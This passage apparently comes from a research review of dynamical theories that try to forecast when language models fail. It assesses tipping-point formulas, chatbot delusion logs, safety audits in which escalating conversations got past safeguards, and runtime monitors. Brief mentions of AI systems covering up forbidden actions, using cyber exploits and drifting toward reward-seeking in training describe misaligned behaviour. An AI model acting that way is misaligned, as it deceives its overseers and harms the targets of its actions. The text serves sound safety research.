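Part of the forecast does follow from the original formula. If we treat the conversation so far as the prompt, earlier bad content brings the tipping point closer. The formula also implies that bad output persists, but much more strongly than it did in the logs. In the one-head model, output stays bad forever once it turns bad. In the logs, the correlation between one chatbot turn and the next was 0.09, compared with −0.07 after shuffling the turns within each conversation, so a bad turn was only about 9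 to 16 percentage points more likely after a bad turn than after a good one.

The original theory's formula suggests that longer good conversations should be more likely to turn bad, because good words in the prompt also bring the tipping point closer. The lack of a length effect therefore fits the theory poorly, but Johnson and Huo count it as support.

They acknowledge that the regression tests a behavioural consequence of the theory rather than the geometry behind it. Most of the labelled conversations were with GPT-4o, whose weights are not public, and the test does not calculate $n^*$ from the chatbots' internal vectors.

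#### Persistent topics and differences between people

The ranking of the odds ratios depends partly on the units of the predictors. If the first predictor, the share of bad content in the history, runs from 0 to 1, its odds ratio compares a completely bad history with a completely good one. A rise of ten percentage points in that share would then multiply the odds by only 1.17, much less than a single bad turn by the user would.

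Persistent topics could also produce this pattern. Suppose 15 per cent of chatbot turns are bad in conversations about one topic and 45 per cent in conversations about another, and no turn influences any other. A conversation's history then reveals its topic, and the odds of a bad turn are 4.6 times as high for the second topic. The user's last message gives a weaker clue to the topic, and length gives none. There is no reason to expect the first two odds ratios to be equal, as Johnson and Huo say, because a topic is much easier to identify from fifty earlier turns than from one message.

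The odds ratio of 1.04 doesn't show that long conversations are harmless either. If chatbots got worse over time, the share of bad turns would rise with length, and a regression that includes this share would attribute much of the effect of length to it.

Differences between people matter too. One person supplied 31 per cent of the messages, and five people supplied only one conversation each. Johnson and Huo's regression adjusts the margins of error for correlation within each person, but this does not by itself remove differences between people from the odds ratio.

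The labels may also exaggerate persistence. The labelling model received each message together with the three before it, so a delusional message may have influenced the label of the next. The model also reported many false matches. In a random sample of 280 checks, it reported 49 matches, and most human reviewers agreed with only 19 of them. If the model repeatedly mislabels one user's fiction as delusion, for example, the errors will look like persistent bad behaviour.

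Finally, the study selected people who had been harmed and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so it can't test whether a theory predicts which conversations will go wrong.

#### A rival model of the same logs

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a different model to the same 19 people's logs. In their model, each delusional message raises the odds of later ones, and this effect fades exponentially. The model estimates separate effects of the user on the chatbot, the chatbot on the user, and each on itself, with a separate baseline for each person.

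The baseline odds of a delusional chatbot message were about five times as high for a person one standard deviation above the average as for a person one standard deviation below it. These differences between people could account for much of an odds ratio of 4.7. But they do not explain everything, because earlier messages still predicted later ones after Mehta and colleagues allowed for these differences.

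The user had the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but it halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on itself was weaker at first and took 2.5 turns to halve, so only about 6 per cent of a message's influence remains after ten turns. But because delusional messages often came close together, this effect accumulated and became the largest of the four on average. A model in which influence fades can therefore explain why history matters without a permanent tipping point.

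Mehta and colleagues say that their data can't establish cause and effect. Their model has baselines for people but not for conversations, so a persistent topic could still look like the chatbot influencing itself. Researchers could test this without exposing anyone to harm by taking a real conversation, replacing the chatbot's last delusional message with a sensible one, and letting a model write the next reply. If the reply became less delusional while the topic and the user's words stayed the same, the chatbot's text would be part of the cause.

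The fitted model could also show whether conversations have a tipping point. If its equations allow two stable rates of delusional messages, one low and one high, a conversation could cross from one to the other. With only one stable rate, every conversation should eventually return to it.

### Chatbot audits as evidence

Johnson and Huo also cite two audits by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. For "Fake Friend", published in August 2025, the group sent ChatGPT 60 risky prompts, 20 times each. It found harmful content in 53 per cent of the 1,200 responses. The share ranged from 44 per cent for self-harm to 66 per cent for eating disorders.

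Johnson and Huo match four features of these results to parts of their formula: harm rates differed between subjects, changes to the context could get past the safeguards, harm became more severe once it began, and the same prompt sometimes gave different outcomes. They argue that these are not generic properties of language models, but ordinary explanations fit at least as well. For example, safety training may be stronger on self-harm than on eating disorders, and random sampling gives varied answers to the same prompt.

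They made one direct calculation, using Pythia-12B, a different and much older model, on eight prompts that the audit used as case studies. The order parameter had the predicted sign for all eight. This result would be more informative if the set had included prompts that ChatGPT answered safely. If all eight answers were harmful, always predicting harm would have been just as accurate.

The group's second audit, "Killer Apps" (March 2026), tested ten chatbots with conversations that moved in four stages towards planning a violent attack. The share of harmful responses ranged from 31 per cent for Claude to 100 per cent for Perplexity. Johnson and Huo treat the escalation as bad content added to the context one turn at a time. That could explain why many chatbots failed, but they did not use their formula to predict which would fail most often. A forecast is possible for at least one model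 in the audit, DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek has released its weights. Someone could calculate $n^*$ before each reply and check whether the first harmful answer comes when the formula predicts.

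## What alignment work could use from these theories

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, so it would help them to know in advance where a model will fail. A dynamical theory could help them set safe operating ranges, raise an alarm while a model is running, identify risky prompts or rule out remedies that can't work. So far, these theories have helped most with ruling out remedies.

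### Safe operating ranges

With an operating range, an engineer would know which depths, input lengths and temperatures to avoid. For depth, the exponents tested on 16-layer image classifiers can help engineers choose settings that train well, but not predict how a trained model will behave. No theory yet gives the input length at which a particular model starts to make mistakes.

*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) contains the most detailed temperature map, which describes a modified form of generation. Jones's program averages the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back as the next input instead of drawing one token. The prompt stays fixed and the model keeps only the latest average, so the state doesn't grow and can return to an earlier value. Some recent reasoning methods use similar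 feedback.

Changing the temperature alone made this loop chaotic in 11 of 14 models, meaning that tiny differences between two runs kept growing and the loop never settled into a repeating cycle. In four long sweeps, chaos appeared only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, interspersed with settings where the model repeated a fixed text. A small change in the state is multiplied at each step by

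$$\frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\,J$$

Here *J* describes how strongly the network responds to a change in its input, and $\Sigma_p$ measures how widely the vectors of the likely next tokens are spread. Both have a maximum size, so at a high enough temperature every difference must shrink, and the loop always ends in the same state. For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, however, this guarantee starts at a temperature of at least 2,700, more than a thousand times higher than any at which the sweeps found chaos. An ordinary sampler at that temperature would choose tokens almost at random.

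The map of chaotic settings also changes with the prompt. Jones compared 18 other prompts with the original across the same grid of temperatures and steering strengths. For each of these prompts, only 1 to 37 per cent of the settings that were chaotic for it or the original were chaotic for both. An engineer who measured a safe range on one prompt would therefore know little about the safe range for another.

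An operating range needs a margin, as the example of ships shows. Farid explains that as waves grow, the set of starting positions from which a ship stays upright breaks up into thin fingers, so the ship can capsize from some positions well before the waves are large enough to make its upright state unstable. Farid found no study of whether the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts breaks up in the same way.

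A textbook stability limit can also be too strict, so crossing it doesn't mean that a training run is about to fail. Gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss is stable only if the curvature stays below 2 divided by the step size. In a small transformer that Farid trained, several curvatures were 5 to 14 per cent above this limit, and training continued.

### A warning while the model is running

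Johnson and Huo propose using the sign of their order parameter, $x = C\cdot(D-B)$, as a warning after every turn of a conversation. This would take little compute, because the developer can calculate *B* and *D* beforehand. They say that current alignment methods provide no such warning.

They tested this sign on three prompts in models with up to 12 billion parameters, but not on a chatbot's internal states during real conversations. Nobody has reported how early the warning would come in a live conversation or how often it would be false.

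False alarms matter because serious failures are rare. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of harmful answers and 10 per cent of harmless ones, fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A score of 19 out of 21 on prompts chosen to cause trouble can't show whether a monitor would be useful in ordinary traffic.

Jones reports a different kind of early signal: in 23 of 24 settings of the smallest model, about 20 steps of a run were enough to tell whether small differences would keep growing over the long term. The method requires a run already under way, so it does not forecast from the weights and the prompt alone. It also detects instability rather than harm, and a stable loop can repeat a false statement.

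### Risky prompts and conversations

Researchers already know some features of risky inputs. Long runs of identical tokens cause copying errors, while difficult problems and structured output make loops more likely. An engineer can check for these without any theory. Attempts to predict fabrication from a model's state before it answers have mostly reflected the type of question or beaten chance by a modest margin.

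Jones ran the most careful test of whether a dynamical measurement adds anything. Qwen2.5-7B answered 4,000 two-digit multiplication problems by ordinary token sampling, and Jones classified each prompt by whether the modified feedback loop was chaotic for it. Accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower on the chaotic prompts, which at first looks like a useful warning.

But the chaotic prompts were also harder. After Jones controlled for difficulty, using measures chosen before the sampling, the difference was 0.15 points in the other direction, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to 1.7. The model's uncertainty about its first token, which is much easier to calculate than the behaviour of a feedback loop, explained nearly all of the original gap. In a second comparison, slight steering switched 508 of 1,000 prompts between chaotic and non-chaotic, but accuracy hardly changed.

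The result covers one model and one kind of arithmetic, so a link could still exist for other tasks. But it shows how easily a dynamical quantity can appear to predict errors when it only reflects how hard the question is.

### Remedies that cannot work

Showing that a remedy will fail is easier than forecasting a failure, because you only need to find one cause that the remedy doesn't remove. When repeated text keeps a model in a loop, changing only the temperature leaves that text in place, and Farid's controllers did no better than a fixed temperature. Chen and Wang's limit on the DRY penalty likewise showed which loops the penalty would miss.

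Jones's experiments give a similar result about reproducibility. Graphics processors add numbers in a different order depending on which other requests they are handling, so the same prompt can produce slightly different rounding errors. Software that keeps the order constant removes this variation. But in a chaotic run, other tiny differences, such as those between two processors, generally grow at the same rate, so keeping the order constant can't make such runs reproducible across machines.

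To check whether accumulated errors were the problem, Jones reset the model's stored state to that of a reference run before every step. In an arithmetic test with the smallest model, the share of answers that changed depending on how requests were grouped fell from 47 to 0.8 per cent. This confirms that the problem comes from errors building up, but resetting the state isn't a practical remedy because it requires the reference run.

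An experiment by Jaca and colleagues suggests that a better remedy might need to put text out of the model's reach, which removes its influence. They made a very small change to the vectors of a prompt and limited how many earlier tokens the model could attend to. With a window of intermediate length, the altered prompt left the window before it had changed any generated token, so the texts generated from the original and altered prompts never diverged. With a long window, they eventually did. This fits Farid's view that a loop is stored in the context.

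This suggests deleting or replacing the harmful text in a conversation that has turned harmful, instead of adjusting the sampler. The inference is plausible, but nobody has tested it on such conversations.

Developers can steer a model by adding a vector to its residual stream, for example one associated with honesty. Even if they choose the vector for its meaning, steering may also change the model's stability in ways they don't expect. Jones steered the smallest model with a vector built from philosophical sentences, and its feedback loop was chaotic at 6.8 per cent of settings. With three random vectors of the same length, the loop was chaotic at 7.6 to 12.5 per cent of settings.

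### The problem of naming failures in advance

The order parameter depends on examples of good and bad answers that someone has to choose in advance. Johnson and Huo suggest that a medical assistant could use clinical guidelines as good examples and documented misdiagnoses as bad ones. For a legal assistant, they suggest case law and records of lawyers punished for misconduct.

This approach covers harms that people have already documented. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes less familiar ones, including AI systems using cyber exploits against real targets and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Developers might easily not have written suitable examples before the first such case. An agent can also do harm through a series of ordinary commands, none of which resembles a bad phrase.

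The order parameter is also very close to an ordinary probe. One of the simplest probes assigns a state *C* to whichever group has the nearer average. Expanding the squared distances shows that *C* is closer to the bad average *D* than to the good average *B* when

$$C\cdot(D-B) > \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|D\|^2-\|B\|^2\big)$$

The left side is *x*. Johnson and Huo compare it with zero, while the probe compares it with the right side. If the two average vectors are equally long, the methods always give the same result. So when it is used to separate good states from bad ones, the order parameter is a probe with a threshold of zero.

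A program can recognise repetition, failed training and miscounting without judging what a text means. This may be one reason why the predictions of theories about these failures have been easier to test. Alignment researchers care most about deception and harmful advice, which are much harder to define.

### What a theory adds to a probe

Huo and Johnson reply that *x* is more than a classifier. They derive it from the equations of attention instead of training it on examples, and they treat a bad answer as a first passage, the moment when a moving quantity first reaches a boundary. A probe scores the present state, while an equation for how the score changes could also give the time until failure and show which changes to the prompt would make failure happen sooner.

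This is a good reply in principle. For example, an ordinary probe would not provide the formula's prediction that good content in the prompt can bring the tipping point closer.

There is little evidence for the predicted time. Johnson and Huo simulated a complete transformer block, with ten attention heads, normalisation and an MLP, from 50 random starting points. The formula for attention alone predicted a change from good to bad at step 4, and 40 of the 50 simulations changed at step 5. However, they had set the attention matrices to simple patterns with a little random noise, which is close to the case the formula describes. The result shows that adding the other components does not necessarily make the formula inaccurate. In trained models, they have tested only whether the change is immediate or delayed.

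Jones's results show that exact times are possible with trained weights, at least in the modified loop. One version of the smallest model repeats "is it" indefinitely until the steering strength passes a threshold, where the repeating state disappears. Just past the threshold, the model still lingers near the old loop before moving on. Let *u* be the state's position along the one direction that matters there, and ε the distance past the threshold. Each repetition changes *u* by

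$$a\varepsilon + bu^2$$

Jones calculated *a* and *b* from the network's derivatives, without fitting them to any run. The model should repeat the phrase about $\pi/\sqrt{ab\,\varepsilon}$ times. For the "is it" loop, *ab* is about 123, which gives about 28 repetitions at ε = 0.0001 and about 57 when ε is a quarter of that.

The test used four other thresholds, and every forecast was fixed before the runs it covered. In 42 of 48 cases, the measured wait was within one repetition of the forecast, and all six misses came from one threshold. These are among the best predictions in the field, but they require finding the loop and its threshold first. The method also doesn't predict whether the text that follows will be harmful.

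### Sensitive dependence and the limits of prediction

Even a correct theory may be unable to predict an exact text. If a small difference between two runs grows by the same factor at every step, its size after *t* steps is

$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\delta_0$ is the initial difference and λ is the Lyapunov exponent. In the chaotic settings of one of Jones's maps, the median λ was 0.30. A rounding error of $10^{-16}$, typical of 64-bit arithmetic, would then grow to 1 per cent in about 107 steps. Making the arithmetic a thousand times more precise would delay this by only 23 steps. Exact prediction therefore has a horizon, and better measurements move it very little.

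Statistical predictions can still work beyond that horizon. Meteorologists can't forecast the weather on a particular day next June, but they know how much rain usually falls in June. Similarly, a theory might predict how often a model gives a harmful answer to a certain kind of prompt without predicting which answers will be harmful.

Jones measured the effect by running the same loops twice, changing only how the processor grouped them. In 64-bit arithmetic, the two runs moved more than 1 per cent apart in 190 of 192 chaotic loops and 10 of 192 periodic ones. The most likely words came to differ in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. The contrast disappeared in bfloat16, where almost all the runs separated within a step or two.

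Runs diverge differently in ordinary generation because the model has to choose whole tokens. Jaca and colleagues studied a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters under greedy decoding. They changed the prompt's vectors by about the rounding step of the model's 16-bit arithmetic. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs produced the same tokens at first, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then the runs produced different tokens, and the texts quickly separated.

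The difference jumped instead of growing smoothly, so they couldn't obtain a reliable Lyapunov exponent for the whole process and measured the number of tokens before the first disagreement. Their results are good evidence of sensitive dependence, but weaker evidence of chaos in the strict mathematical sense. The jump probably happens when two tokens have almost the same score, so a small difference can reverse their order. A theory could then predict how often these near-ties occur, even if it couldn't predict each one.

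A model's final answer is often more stable than its wording. When Jones changed how requests were grouped, Qwen2.5-7B, using ordinary greedy reasoning, changed 2.3 per cent of its answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Three reasoning models that sampled their tokens changed between 10 and 22 per cent of their answers, but only on problems where the model reached a length limit. None of the 477 sampled answers that finished within the limits under both groupings changed.

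Predicting whether an answer will fail therefore looks more realistic than predicting which sentence it will fail in. This is a problem for using $n^*$ to predict the exact point of failure.

### Other ways to forecast behaviour

Dynamical theories also have to compete with methods that need no account of how attention works. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query will make a model produce a specified bad output. It then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to a much larger number of queries. Suppose a query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions. A hundred trials would probably produce none, but a million users asking the same question would receive them about a hundred times.

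The method still requires someone to specify the bad output. It also assumes that the test queries resemble future ones and that the most dangerous queries keep following the same statistical pattern. But it gives developers a way to estimate, before release, how many failures to expect. No dynamical theory of attention has yet done this for a deployed model.

Another approach is to predict which traits a model will acquire in reinforcement learning, where training rewards outputs that score well. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that, for the same computing budget, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means pursuing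 whatever the grader rewards instead of the intended goal.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. These theories are also dynamical, but they describe how behaviour changes over training steps. Developers could use them as an early warning that a trait may become common, but not to identify the prompt on which it will appear.

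The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that one model increasingly sided with its grader as reinforcement learning continued. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The null result doesn't refute the earlier one, since the models and their training differ. A useful theory should predict which training runs produce the effect.

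Monitors that translate internal activity into text are closest to practical use. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. These monitors are increasingly needed because models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

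One such tool, the Jacobian lens, uses the same mathematics as stability analysis. It averages the network's derivatives over many positions in text to find which concepts an internal state represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar states, averaging each group separately and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. A tool like this could reveal a concept nobody had listed beforehand, which *x* can't do. But it describes what the model represents now, so it does not by itself forecast a later failure.

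### A decisive test

One experiment on a recent open-weight model, such as the 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon*, could settle whether the $n^*$ formula is more than a probe. Researchers would write 2,000 factual questions that each need an answer of several sentences, and use half to choose the phrases, the layer and the method of averaging. The other half would cover different subjects and stay unseen until the forecasts were public.

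For each unseen question, they would register three predictions based on the prompt alone, without generating even the first token:

- the probability that the answer contains a false statement
- the number of the first false sentence
- whether that sentence would come earlier or later if they added a particular correct statement to the prompt

The model would then answer each question once with greedy decoding and 20 times at its recommended temperature. Judges who had not seen the forecasts would mark the first sentence that contradicted a reference answer. Off-topic or repetitive text would count separately, so that common failures of another kind couldn't raise the score.

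The first baseline would be a constant guess, based on the failure rate and the typical position of the first error in the first 1,000 questions. The next two would be probes trained on the same internal vectors, one to predict whether an answer fails and one to predict where. Jones's result suggests adding a fourth, the model's uncertainty about its first token.

A thousand questions should be enough. If 30 per cent of the greedy answers failed and half of those began well, there would be about 150 delayed failures for testing the timing. Rerunning the greedy answers with the requests batched differently would show how many outcomes depend on rounding errors. No forecast made from the prompt could be expected to get those outcomes right.

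The formula would show the advantage that Huo and Johnson claim only if it predicted when answers fail better than the probes do and also correctly predicted how the added statement shifts the error. The researchers should also leave one kind of failure, such as invented citations, out of both the phrases and the probes' training. Testing both methods on that kind of failure would show how much protection each gives against failures that nobody named in advance.
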